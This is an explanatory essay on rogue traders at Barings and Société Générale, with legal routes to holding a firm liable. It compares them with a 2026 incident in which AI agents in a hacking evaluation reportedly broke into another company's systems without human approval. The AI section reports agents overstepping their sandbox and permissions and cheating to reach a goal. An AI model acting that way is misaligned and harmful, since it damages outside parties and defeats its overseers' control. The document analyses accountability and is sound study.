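# Rogue traders and autonomous AI: who answers when a firm says it lost control

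## What a firm claims when it says that a trader or a model went rogue

A rogue trader takes large positions without authority and hides them from the employer. The best-known rogue traders destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995 and cost Société Générale billions in 2008 and UBS billions in 2011. Banks have usually explained such losses as the work of one dishonest person. In 2026, developers of artificial intelligence gave a similar explanation when they reported that their models had broken into outside computer systems although nobody had told them to. When a firm gives this kind of explanation, courts and regulators have to decide how much of the responsibility stays with the firm.

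The two kinds of announcement can sound alike. In September 2011, UBS reported a loss "due to unauthorized trading by a trader in its Investment Bank" (UBS, 2011). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which explains a break-in by the company's own models, warns that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI's sentence is qualified by the words "without proper safeguards", and the UBS announcement has no similar qualification.

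A rogue-actor account, in its full form, is a firm's claim that harm came from one person or system that acted without authority, out of sight, and in a way that the firm could not reasonably have stopped. If the actor is an AI system, and the firm argues that it is not liable or is less liable because the system caused the harm on its own, the firm is raising an autonomy defence. Either way the account bundles together three claims, and each can be true or false. So every case, whether of a trader or of a model, raises the same three questions:

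1. Authority: did the actor do something that the firm had not authorised?
2. Concealment: was the conduct out of the firm's sight?
3. Prevention: was the firm unable, with reasonable care, to prevent the harm or stop it?

Whether a trader lacked authority, whether he hid his trades, and whether the firm could have stopped him are separate questions. A trader who breaks a limit while the desk manager looks on acts without authority but hides nothing. A trader who books false trades may hide them well from that manager even though another department holds records that would expose them within a week. A bank often has proof of the deceit early, but that proof doesn't show that the bank was helpless.

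The timing of firms' statements encourages the mistake. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) came out three days after the bank announced its loss and made all three claims: the trader had acted outside his job, had invented trades to disguise his real position, and had "successively circumvent[ed] all the controls". The bank had good evidence for the first two, because the trader had already admitted inventing trades. It can hardly have had good evidence for the third, since its own inspectors, the central bank and the police were all still investigating. UBS was more careful in 2011 and left a committee of its board to assess its controls. OpenAI had carried out an investigation by the time it published its explanation, five weeks after disclosing its part in the break-in, and it conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

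### Futures, margin and cash

Much of the trading in the large bank cases was in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. For futures on a share index, the parties settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. A trader who has bought the contract (a "long" position) gains when the index rises, and one who has sold it (a "short" position) gains when it falls.

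Neither side pays the full price at the start. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller so that each can count on payment, and asks both for a deposit, called margin. CME Group's *The Benefits of Futures Margin* puts the deposit at typically 3 to 12 per cent of the contract's value. Margin is not a down payment, and the trader does not own the underlying shares or goods.

CME Group, which runs several large American futures exchanges, illustrates a margin call with an example that uses old numbers. One contract on the S&P 500 share index is worth $50 for every index point. With the index at 1,050, the contract is worth $52,500, and a trader who buys it deposits $4,000. The balance must not drop below $3,200. The next day the index falls by 10 points, and the $500 loss reduces the balance to $3,500. If the index falls by another 10 points the day after, the balance drops to $3,000,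 and the trader receives a margin call, which is a demand for the $1,000 needed to bring the deposit back to $4,000. The index has fallen by less than 2 per cent, but the trader has lost a quarter of the deposit. A trader with 10,000 of these contracts, a position of $525 million, would lose $10 million in cash over the same two days.

In *The role of margins in centrally cleared derivatives markets*, written for Sweden's central bank, Blanck (2025) explains that clearing members have to meet margin requirements at least once a day. A trader who does not pay may have the position closed. An owner of shares that have lost value can do nothing and hope they recover. With a losing future, somebody at the bank has to send money out day after day, so a rogue trader can hide only the reason for the payments.

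Margin payments are weaker evidence against a bank than they first appear. A large bank pays and receives margin on many positions, and one trader's share may not stand out. Many of those positions are hedges that lose money in one place while they make it in another. Société Générale said in its note that the trader's futures were genuine, that their volumes were normal for a large investment bank, and that it checked and settled the margin calls as it would any others. A hidden position that is making money brings in cash, so it alarms fewer people, though it is just as unauthorised.

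### Who checks a trader

Banks split the handling of a trade between the front office, whose staff trade, and the back office, whose separate staff confirm, settle and record the trades. Many banks also have a middle office, which Société Générale described as one of the departments that control traders. If a trader agrees to buy something from another bank and enters the trade into the system, the back office asks the other bank to confirm the terms, compares the answer with the trader's entry, and on the due date pays the money and takes delivery. A dishonest trader can invent the entry but, without access to the later steps, cannot easily invent the other bank's confirmation or its cash. Q McCallum, in a comparison of rogue traders and AI agents that the publisher O'Reilly reprinted, also says that separating these duties keeps traders from logging their own fake trades.

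A break is a mismatch that staff find when they compare two sets of records. Most breaks have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped price or a late confirmation. The quickest way to clear one is to ask the trader what happened, but a trader who made a false entry has the most reason to lie about it. A trader who knows the back office can also pick trades that are checked late. Société Générale reported fictitious trades that involved no cash and needed no immediate confirmation, and UBS reported fictitious trades with a delayed settlement date. At Société Générale, the check eventually produced a break when the bank named as the other party said it did not recognise the trades.

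The two offices are part of what bankers call the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers and operations staff who do the daily checking, including the trader's own boss and the back office. The second is the risk, finance and compliance departments, which set limits and test the figures and are supposed to be independent of the trading desk. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the first two are doing their jobs.

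A bank that gives a full rogue-actor account is saying that one person got past all of these people and that none of them was at fault. That can happen, but the checks also leave records of limit breaches, unexplained profits, breaks that stay open for weeks and audit recommendations that nobody carries out. An official inquiry can collect these records and ask who received each warning and what they did next. A bank's announcement in the first week is rarely based on such evidence, although the prevention question depends on it.

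### AI agents and evaluations

An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, without a person approving each step. It may pass parts of the task to other agents or create new ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, points out that an agent can currently do this without any record of the legal authority under which each new agent acts. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations with some safeguards switched off, because they learn little about whether a model could break into a computer system if it refuses to try. OpenAI gives roughly this reason, saying that it tests its models' hacking ability to learn what they can do and to decide which safeguards they need before release. The main protection for outsiders in such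 a test is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer system that the agent should not be able to leave.

An agent's authority is less clear than a trader's. A trader has a job description and a set of limits, while an agent has a task written in words and permissions set in software, and the task and permissions may not match. Commentators on the OpenAI break-in disagreed about the word "rogue" for a similar reason. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that the agent did the hack "all by itself". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also uses "gone rogue", on the grounds that no human knew of or approved the agents' entry into another company's networks. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the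 term in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), saying that the agent did what the developer had asked and did so by cheating.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because people set the goal and nobody approved the means. Dubach says in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the models took many actions without anyone's approval, but that people still chose the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions. Similarly, a bank asks its traders to make money but forbids some ways of making it.

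Others object to the word "rogue" because it suits the firms. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that if the public thinks of agents as autonomous, it will overlook the responsibility of the people who build them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, made a similar complaint in September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This argument works well for an agent that follows its instructions, but less well for one that does something else on the way, which is the kind of case the autonomy defence is about. A firm can also use self-serving language about an event it could not have prevented, so the choice of words does not answer any of the three questions.

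### Three legal routes to the firm

Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, expects existing law to cope with many of the mistakes that AI agents make, but sees harder questions where delegation turns into loss of control. A claimant can take broadly three legal routes, though the details differ by country. A firm's claim that a trader or model went rogue is a better answer to some of these routes than to others.

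Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the work, whether or not the employer was at fault. If a delivery driver runs somebody over, the delivery company pays, even if it trained the driver well, did not know how the driver was driving and could not have prevented the accident. The company can only sometimes escape liability by showing that the driver acted without authority. It is still liable if the driver speeds against orders, because the driver is still making its deliveries, but not if the driver borrows the van at night to rob a shop. A trader who trades far beyond the limits looks more like the speeding driver, at least if the aim was to make profits for the bank.

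Vicarious liability runs into a different difficulty with an AI agent, because it requires a wrong by another person and the law does not treat a model as a person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes agents as actors that lack personhood and liability but can still affect the world. A court might extend the rule by analogy, or it might treat the agent as equipment and ask what the firm itself did with it.

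Attribution is the set of legal rules that determine whose acts and knowledge count as the company's own. A company can only know or intend something through people, so these rules matter wherever a claim or an offence depends on knowledge or intent. A director's knowledge will often count as the company's, but a junior trader's will often not if the trader hides it from everyone senior, especially if the company is the victim. A rogue-actor account is strongest in such cases, because proof of concealment is strong evidence that the company did not know.

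Attribution can also matter when the bank sues, for instance when it claims against auditors who missed the fraud. The auditors may reply that the bank's own people knew about the fraud or were careless. Carelessness can lead a court to find contributory fault and reduce the claim because the bank's own failings helped to cause the loss.

With AI agents, there may be no human who has the guilty knowledge. Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, who did not accept that agents act independently of their creators. But the main American statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires that a person gained access intentionally, and it is hard to find that person when an agent has chosen the target itself.

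The remaining route is the duty of control, a firm's own legal duty to organise, supervise and limit what people and systems do in its name. The duty may come from negligence law or from regulation, and a regulator can penalise a bank for poor controls even when the bank itself lost the most. Because the firm is answering for its own failings, the claimant need not show that a trader's knowledge belonged to the bank or that a model can commit a legal wrong. "We never authorised it" is a weak defence, because stopping unauthorised conduct is a large part of the duty's purpose. The firm has a better defence if the conduct was concealed in a way that would have defeated reasonable checks, but most of the argument will be about prevention.

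In negligence, that argument usually includes foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable firm would have expected harm of this kind. The parties can disagree about how broadly to define the kind of harm. A developer can say that nobody could have predicted which unknown software flaws its agents would find. The claimant can reply that the developer was testing whether the agents could break into computer systems, so a break-in was the obvious thing to guard against.

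The duty of control probably matters more for agents than for traders, because a bank can rely to some extent on a trader's fear of dismissal or prison. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such deterrents do not apply to agents, although separated duties and audit trails carry over from human organisations. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that holding a firm liable afterwards does not explain what would have kept the agent from taking a shortcut. The threat of liability protects outsiders only if it leads the firm to put controls in place before the agent starts work.

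## Barings, 1995: Nick Leeson, two official inquiries and the court cases

Barings, a British merchant bank more than 230 years old, went into administration on 26 February 1995. Its losses came from Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of a small subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, at first described a failure "centred on one rogue trader in Singapore" (quoted in Human Factors 101, *Barings Bank*). By July he had the report of an official inquiry, and he told MPs that the causes also included "serious failures of controls and managerial confusion" at the bank (Hansard, 1995). A second inquiry, in Singapore, accused two senior executives of a cover-up.

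### Account 88888

Leeson joined Barings Securities, the group's securities company in London, in 1989 and worked mainly in settlements, a back-office job. Early in 1992 he applied to a London regulator, the Securities and Futures Authority, to register as a dealer. The regulator discovered that he had falsely denied having unpaid court debts, and Barings Securities withdrew the application. In April the company sent him to Singapore. Nobody told the exchange there, SIMEX, about the false statement, according to Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*, an article based on the Singapore inspectors' report.

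In Singapore, Leeson at first carried out orders for clients of other Barings companies. In 1993 he also began to trade with the group's own money, using a strategy that Barings called "switching". The same future on the Nikkei 225, a Japanese share index, traded in both Singapore and Osaka, and the two prices sometimes differed slightly. A trader could buy where the contract was cheaper, sell where it was more expensive, and reverse both trades once the gap closed. Every purchase had a matching sale, so a fall in the index would cost almost nothing overall. Leeson had no permission to hold unmatched positions overnight or to sell options, but he began doing both almost as soon as he arrived.

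Leeson opened account 88888 on 3 July 1992. In the subsidiary's system it was an error account, which brokers use to hold mismatched trades until someone resolves them. Leeson asked a systems consultant to remove it from the daily reports to London. *Not Just One Man* notes that the account still appeared in a separate margin file that Singapore sent to London. The case study quotes the British inquiry's report at length and explains how Leeson produced his false profits.

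Leeson relied on cross-trades, in which one member of the exchange is both buyer and seller. On 26 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 16,276 Nikkei contracts from the switching account at 18,210. Leeson then had the settlements staff split the trade into smaller lots and change the prices, so that the subsidiary's books showed an average of 18,378. At 500 yen per point per contract, the extra 168 points moved about 1.37 billion yen of profit into the switching account, where London would see it, and left an equal loss in account 88888. Barings was on both sides of every trade, so it made nothing overall. Five such entries between 20 and 26 January moved a net 2.2 billion yen, well over US$20 million.

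Leeson also had to hide the account's deficit on the dates when auditors or head office would look at the books. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a barristers' summary of the later court case, describes several methods. At the end of September 1992, he arranged a payment from Barings Securities that arrived on 1 October, and he recorded it as received on 30 September. He did much the same in December. In most months from February 1993, he had staff cancel the balance with a false entry at the month end and reverse the entry the next day. He also sold options, for which the seller receives a fee, called a premium, at once but bears the loss later if the market moves the wrong way. He used the premiums to offset the deficit, which made the loss look smaller while the bank's risk grew.

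Leeson could hardly have done most of this if the back office had been independent, but he ran it as well as the trading. The Singapore inspectors wrote that the staff "did his bidding" (quoted in The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*). He hid his activities much better from London than from the Singapore office. *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995) describes confidential documents in which the administrators' investigators concluded that floor traders there knew that much of the profitable arbitrage "was in fact a fiction".

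### Cash from London

Leeson lost money every year, and Barings believed that he was making it. *Not Just One Man* reproduces the British inquiry's figures:

| Period | Profit that Leeson reported | Actual loss | Total loss at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million | £827 million |

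Closing the remaining positions brought total losses to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

Leeson needed cash every day to pay margin on his losing futures positions. He could at first take it from customers' deposits, because SIMEX made the subsidiary collect more margin from customers than it had to pass on to the exchange. By early 1994 this was no longer enough, and he began asking Barings Securities in London for US dollars that he did not link to any particular customer. London sent the money. By the end of 1994 Barings offices in London and Tokyo had advanced a total of US$354 million, and they sent another US$835 million in the first two months of 1995.

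Managers in London attributed the payments to switching, which required margin on two exchanges at once, and thought that much of the money was a short-term loan to clients whose own payments had not yet arrived. But Clarke told MPs that Barings was apparently lending clients more than £300 million while holding only about £31 million of collateral from them. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. The Singapore subsidiary had just one outside client of its own, so the other supposed borrowers had to be clients of London or Tokyo, and those offices could have checked.

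At the end of 1994 the hidden loss was £208 million and the group's recorded capital was about £350 million, so Barings might have survived if it had found the loss then. By then Leeson had sold many options, and he would profit from them only if the Nikkei stayed roughly between 19,000 and 20,000. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, and the index fell by about 1,000 points on 23 January, to 17,950. Leeson could have limited the damage by selling futures, but he bought them instead, perhaps because he thought the market had overreacted or hoped to push it back up. Account 88888 had no net position in Nikkei futures before the earthquake, but it held about 27,000 contracts on 27 January and more than 60,000 on 22 February.

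At one point in early February 1995, Leeson had recovered all his losses since the start of the year, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. But in the last two weeks all his markets moved against his positions, and a quarter of the final loss came on a single day. He fled Singapore on 23 February. Three-quarters of the £827 million was lost in 1995, so a manager who acted on a warning at Christmas or even in late January could still have prevented most of the loss.

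### The warnings and who received them

The earliest warning was the size of Leeson's profits. Switching was supposed to carry little risk and was open to rivals with more capital, yet at one point it brought in more than 60 per cent of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business. High profits can have an innocent explanation, but somebody should have looked for the reason, and the management committee saw the profits and never analysed them. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the British inquiry that the earnings were "pleasantly surprising". Senior managers assumed that most of the 1994 profit came from Nikkei futures, although Leeson's own reports showed about five times as much from Japanese government bonds. Ron Baker and Mary Walz, who were responsible for Leeson's business in London, put the profits down to good communication between offices and a large flow of client orders.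 Barings planned to pay him a bonus of £450,000 for 1994.

In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors examined the Singapore subsidiary and called Leeson's control of both the front and back offices "an excessive concentration of powers". They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and approving reconciliations of the bank accounts and the SIMEX account. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager and a director of the subsidiary, told them that Leeson would give up these duties "with immediate effect". Leeson gave up none of them, and no senior manager in London checked. The auditors also asked for an experienced person to run the back office. Management replied that there was not enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

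Meanwhile, Leeson's requests for money had begun to look odd to the staff who paid them. From November 1994 the Singapore office usually asked for a round sum and divided it equally between clients' positions and the bank's own. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, thought this "quite too much of a coincidence" but put it down to poor bookkeeping. David Hughes, a manager in the treasury department, recalled colleagues saying that "this cannot be right". Hawes had tried to see Leeson in Singapore in October, but Leeson had arranged at the last minute to be in London. In November Hawes suggested another visit, which did not happen until February. Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London, then discovered that a clerk in Singapore knew the total needed each day and made up the individual figures to match it. Gleeson and Eisenhammer reported that the sum Barings could not reconcile had grown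 from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million.

On 5 January 1995 SIMEX contacted the subsidiary about a margin shortfall of roughly US$100 million in the secret account, which it identified by its number, 88888. Nobody could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away. On 11 January a senior official of the exchange wrote to Jones asking for an explanation and warning that Barings seemed to be financing a customer's margin, which the exchange's rules prohibited. *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* (Eisenhammer, 1995) quotes the official's request: "Please look into the matter." Jones let Leeson draft the reply. London's operational heads did not receive a copy of the letter, but they received other warnings that month. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, passed on rumours that Barings could not meet its margin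 calls. Managers were reassured because they believed the positions were hedged.

The last major warning came from the outside auditors, Coopers & Lybrand. While checking the subsidiary's 1994 accounts in January, they found that 7.7 billion yen, about US$82 million, was missing. Leeson gave no satisfactory explanation for two weeks. He then said that an American firm, Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, owed the money from an options deal he had arranged between it and a French bank, and he supported the story with forged papers. Group finance director Geoffrey Broadhurst, Singapore office head James Bax and investment bank chief executive Peter Norris all learned of the discrepancy. Executives described it as an "operational error" at meetings of the risk committee on 8 February and the management committee on 13 February.

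That description should have alarmed them too. Either Leeson's story was true and he had arranged a large options deal without permission, or the back office he ran had sent about £50 million, roughly a seventh of the group's recorded capital, to the wrong party by mistake.

Most of these warnings had a possible innocent explanation, and the pattern is clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. But the explanation usually came from Leeson, who drafted the reply to the exchange, supplied the auditors with papers and oversaw the clerks who made up the funding figures. Barings needed someone other than Leeson to explain the warnings, and it had the staff and records to do so.

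### The British and Singapore inquiries

The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* on 18 July 1995. The Board attributed the collapse to unauthorised trading, apparently by one individual, who went undetected because basic controls had failed. It did not accept the complexity of the business as an excuse. The problem, in words quoted in FIA's *25 years ago, Barings offers a hard lesson in risk controls* (2020), was mainly that a number of people had failed "to do their jobs properly".

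The Board found that nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson during the whole of 1994. He reported to local managers in Singapore and to the heads of his business elsewhere. Bax thought that Leeson answered to Baker or Walz on trading. Walz thought that Fernando Gueler, a manager in Tokyo, watched the daily trading. Gueler said Baker had told him that Leeson would report to London.

Leeson declined to co-operate with the Board, and legal obstacles kept it from seeing many of the documents in Singapore. Clarke told MPs that the Board could not determine Leeson's motives or even whether he had acted alone, so its conclusion that he had was provisional.

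Singapore's finance ministry had appointed two Price Waterhouse accountants, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, as inspectors, and they reported in October. They agreed that Leeson had deceived the bank and that its controls had failed, but they also blamed "institutional incompetence". According to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*, they faulted senior executives too, for trying to hinder investigation of the discrepancy that the auditors had found.

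The inspectors accused Norris of hiding the discrepancy from other directors and discouraging the auditors from mentioning it in their letters to management. At the risk committee's meeting on 8 February, he told colleagues to keep the minutes brief and not to record further discussion of it. The inspectors also relied on a private meeting between Norris and Leeson in Singapore on 16 February. Norris eventually confirmed that the meeting had taken place but said it lasted three to five minutes, while witnesses said it lasted 60 to 90. The inspectors accused Bax of actively helping to conceal the discrepancy and of giving false evidence under oath. Norris and Bax denied trying to play down the discrepancy or discourage an investigation, but the inspectors wrote that they were "unable to accept their denials".

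The evidence of what Norris did is stronger than the evidence of his motive. The inspectors suggested that he wanted to hide large losses because he had taken over after his predecessor lost £11 million, but they offered this as a motive that "can readily be conjectured". This motive also assumes that Norris knew there were large losses to hide, while the inspectors thought it "hardly crucial" whether management knew of account 88888. They argued that managers could have stayed ignorant only by having "persistently shut themselves from the truth". Singapore later decided not to prosecute Bax or Jones, as the South China Morning Post's *Bax escapes Barings prosecution* reported. That decision left the allegation of a cover-up untested in a criminal court, and it did not clear them of mismanagement.

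Two of the inspectors' other findings are stronger evidence against the claim that Barings could not have stopped Leeson. Staff in London and Singapore, working with incomplete documents, identified account 88888 within hours of concluding that he had fled. They could presumably have done the same in January, when SIMEX gave them the number. The loss at the end of January was only a quarter of its final size, so the inspectors thought Barings could probably have avoided collapse by acting at any time before February.

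### Barings' executives and the Bank of England

Peter Baring told a committee of MPs in May 1996 that "we were deceived" (Eisenhammer, 1996, *Baring denies incompetence and negligence*). He insisted that management had repeatedly asked the relevant questions and that Leeson's profits were not inherently implausible. When MPs asked why one man had run both the front and back offices, he replied that separating them was too obvious to need a rule, "like telling a child not to walk in the middle of the road". But the internal auditors had told the bank in writing that the two were not separate. Baring's deputy, Andrew Tuckey, said that he had not tried to find out how much money was going to Singapore.

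Norris, who appeared in June, accepted a "share of responsibility" and said that parts of the Singapore report were sound and others had no foundation. He explained the failure more usefully than Baring had, saying that when reports are consistent and positive, "critical faculties are less evident" (quoted in Cicutti, *Norris*, 1996). Baker, who had his own conduct to defend, told MPs that senior management, "either knowingly or unknowingly", had "conspired with the fraudster" to keep the problem from the exchange, the auditors and him, The Independent reported. The Securities and Futures Authority banned Norris from working in the City for three years and fined him £10,000. It cleared Baring and Tuckey of direct responsibility.

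The Bank of England, the group's main supervisor, had also missed the problem. Banks normally had to notify it before taking on an exposure worth more than 25 per cent of their capital. In 1993 the Bank gave Barings an informal concession on this rule, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. It also agreed to supervise the bank and the securities company as one unit, after an analysis that the Board said lacked rigour. This loosened control over the money going to Singapore. The Board could not determine whether the delay in reimposing the limit had contributed to the collapse.

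The Board nonetheless thought that the Bank had been entitled to rely on Barings' explanations and on overseas regulators. That view has some merit, because Barings' reports to its regulators contained serious errors and did not reveal the unauthorised positions. But enforcing a cap on exposures doesn't depend on detecting deception, and the Singapore inspectors pointed out that even Barings' inaccurate figures for the end of 1994 showed that it was over the limit.

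Critics also doubted that the Board could judge the Bank fairly. The Bank's Governor, Eddie George, chaired it, although only its independent members reviewed the Bank's role. The journal article *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* accused the Board of passing the blame to Leeson and to one senior official, Christopher Thompson, who resigned. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 1995), the Labour peer Lord Eatwell blamed the collapse on a rogue trader, "a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system", and complained that the Bank had not made a site visit to Barings in three years.

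The Singapore report had a similar gap. Its inspectors criticised SIMEX for accepting Barings' assurances without question but did not mention the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. Each inquiry criticised foreign institutions more harshly than its own country's authorities, so their shared findings about Barings' controls are more persuasive than either inquiry's account of the regulators.

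### Leeson's sentence and the ban on directors

Leeson pleaded guilty in Singapore and was sentenced in December 1995 to six and a half years in prison. The charges were for deceiving the auditors and cheating the exchange, which had returned almost S$115 million it was entitled to keep as security. In *Leeson may appeal against long sentence*, Vines and Farrelly (1995) stressed that he was not on trial for losing the money. The conviction therefore established his deceit, but the court did not need to decide whether Barings could have stopped him.

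British proceedings against the directors dealt with that issue more directly. The government can ask a court to ban an unfit person from running companies, even if that person was not dishonest. The courts banned Norris and Bax for four years each, and Taipei Times (2005) lists Broadhurst, Hawes and two other executives among the others they banned. Bax was banned for "very serious failures of management".

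The case against Baker produced the rule that lawyers still cite. In *In Re Barings Plc, Secretary of State for Trade and Industry* (1998), usually called *Re Barings plc (No 5)*, Mr Justice Jonathan Parker set out a director's duties in three parts:

1. Directors must acquire and keep up enough knowledge of the company's business to do their jobs.
2. They may delegate tasks and trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but they still have a duty to supervise how those people carry out the tasks.
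3. How much supervision is enough depends on the facts, including the director's role in the company.

Under this test, a director who says "I trusted him" has answered only part of the complaint, because the court will also ask whether the trust was reasonable and what the director did to check. The duty to know the business comes first because somebody who does not understand futures cannot sensibly supervise a futures trader. The third part protects directors from liability for everything that goes wrong below them, but it also makes outcomes hard to predict.

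The judge rejected another possible defence, that a director who was grossly incompetent in one job might have managed an easier one, because a court looks at the role the director actually had. The Court of Appeal added in 2000 that a director can be found unfit without having breached a duty, and that a breach does not always make a director unfit. Disqualification protects the public from bad directors but does not compensate anyone, so Barings' creditors had to look elsewhere for money.

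### The claims against the auditors

Barings' liquidators sued the group's auditors for failing to discover the fraud. Coopers & Lybrand's London and Singapore firms settled on undisclosed terms. Deloitte & Touche in Singapore, which had audited the Singapore subsidiary for 1992 and 1993, went to trial. The court had already struck out two parent companies' claims against Deloitte, ruling that a subsidiary's auditor does not owe the parent the same duties as the group's own auditor. This left the subsidiary as the claimant, which raised the question of whether it could recover money for a fraud committed by its own general manager.

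In June 2003, Mr Justice Evans-Lombe found Deloitte negligent on two points. It should not have accepted that the payment of 1 October 1992 belonged in the September accounts. And in 1993 it should have investigated why the subsidiary was due more margin back from the exchange than it held for customers, since this suggested that the subsidiary was trading for itself. Investigating either matter would have led to account 88888. The judge otherwise thought well of the audits. He held that Leeson's control of both the front and back offices was usual for small brokers in Singapore and only slightly increased the risk of unauthorised trading. Both official inquiries had treated that arrangement as a basic failure, but the judge was considering what an outside auditor should have suspected, and he still blamed the subsidiary for not supervising Leeson's back office.

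Deloitte argued that Leeson had lied to it, that the subsidiary was vicariously liable for his lies, and that the subsidiary therefore owed Deloitte as much as Deloitte owed the subsidiary. The judge agreed that the subsidiary was vicariously liable but rejected the rest of the argument, because an auditor that should have detected the lies could not treat them as the cause of its own loss. He relied on *Reeves v Commissioner of Police*, which held that police who had failed to prevent a prisoner's suicide could not avoid liability by pointing to the act they had a duty to guard against.

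Leeson's deceit nevertheless counted against the subsidiary when the judge came to reduce its damages. He attributed Leeson's fault to the company for this purpose and added the failings of its managers, even those whom other Barings companies employed. He found that its managing director and its part-time finance director could each have prevented or detected the fraud by doing their jobs properly. The reduction for contributory fault grew as the warnings accumulated:

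| Period of the loss | Reduction | What Deloitte would pay on a loss of £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 to mid-August 1993 | 50 per cent | £5 million |
| Mid-August to end of December 1993 | 60 per cent | £4 million |
| End of December 1993 to end of April 1994 | 80 per cent | £2 million |

Deloitte owed nothing for losses after April 1994. By then Barings Securities was enabling the fraud by sending dollar payments that it should have investigated, and its managers should have found Leeson out in any case. The judge held that these failings had replaced Deloitte's negligence as the effective cause of the losses. Deloitte had conceded that losses from unauthorised trading were foreseeable, and the judge held that the later losses were still foreseeable even if nobody could have foreseen where the money would come from.

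The cut-off mattered more than the percentages because almost all of the loss came after it. The judge also let Deloitte choose 2 May 1994, when the deficit on account 88888 was at its lowest, as the date for measuring the loss. He used a provision that lets a court excuse a defendant who acted honestly and reasonably, and described Deloitte's negligence as limited and technical. The claim had been for more than £1 billion. It ended in a judgment for just over £1.5 million, according to 7KBW's *Barings -v- Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a page by the chambers of Deloitte's barristers. Accountancy Age's *Deloitte fined £1.5m over Barings* put the legal costs of the ten-month trial at about £5 million.

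## Société Générale, 2008: Jérôme Kerviel and the bank's share of the fault

On 24 January 2008, Société Générale announced that fraud by one trader had cost it €4.9 billion. The trader was Jérôme Kerviel, a junior member of an arbitrage desk in Paris. Reuters, in *SocGen reels from record 7 billion U.S. dollar rogue trader fraud* (2008), called it the biggest rogue trader scandal in history. Jean-Pierre Mustier, the head of the investment bank, was already "convinced he acted alone," according to ProgramBusiness' *Massive Fraud at Societe Generale by Rogue Paris Trader* (2008). Three days later, Société Générale said that Kerviel had learned how the controls worked during five years in its middle offices and had used colleagues' access codes to cancel trades.

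The bank's General Inspection department then assigned more than forty people to investigate. The board announced in its *Press release from the Board of Directors* (2008) that a committee made up only of independent directors would check the causes and size of the losses. In Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), finished on 20 May, the inspectors confirmed that Kerviel had taken unauthorized positions and lied to hide them. But they also found that some checks that would probably have caught him did not exist, and that staff who noticed something odd usually stopped asking once he gave them an answer.

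The inspectors also withdrew the claim that Kerviel had used colleagues' logins without their knowledge. In February, in an interim report attached to the *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008), they wrote that the bank's task force had misread the evidence for seven suspected cases. By May they had found no case of this. The correction matters because a trader who steals passwords is harder to stop than one who enters false trades under his own name.

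*Mission Green* is an internal report, and its conclusions about failures cover only Kerviel's desk, Delta One, and its immediate surroundings. The inspectors could not interview his former manager, who had left the bank. Their criticisms of the bank are persuasive because the inspectors had little reason to exaggerate, but the report is weaker evidence of how far up the bank the failures went.

### How Kerviel hid his positions

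Kerviel dealt in turbo warrants, options that end early if the price of a share or index crosses a set barrier. He quoted prices for the bank's own turbos, and in 2007 he also began to trade competitors' turbos that looked mispriced. In both roles he was supposed to offset each position with an opposite one, so that the bank would gain or lose little when the market moved. Instead he bought or sold huge numbers of index futures without offsetting them.

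Kerviel's main method was to enter a fictitious trade that appeared to cancel a real one. If he had bought €1 billion of futures, he could enter a false sale of the same size. The bank's systems would then show a net position close to zero, and the false trade would appear to lose whatever the real one gained. The inspectors counted 947 such trades, which he later cancelled. The Paris appeal court counted 589. The difference is the 358 trades in which the other party's name was left blank. The inspectors thought that most of these were fictitious but accepted that a few might be ordinary booking errors.

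Once Kerviel closed a position, the profit or loss became final and he needed another way to hide it. He used pairs of false trades in the same security at different prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in Solarworld, a solar energy company, at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. The two entries left no position but created a false loss of €22.7 million, which offset a real profit. The inspectors found 115 of these pairs.

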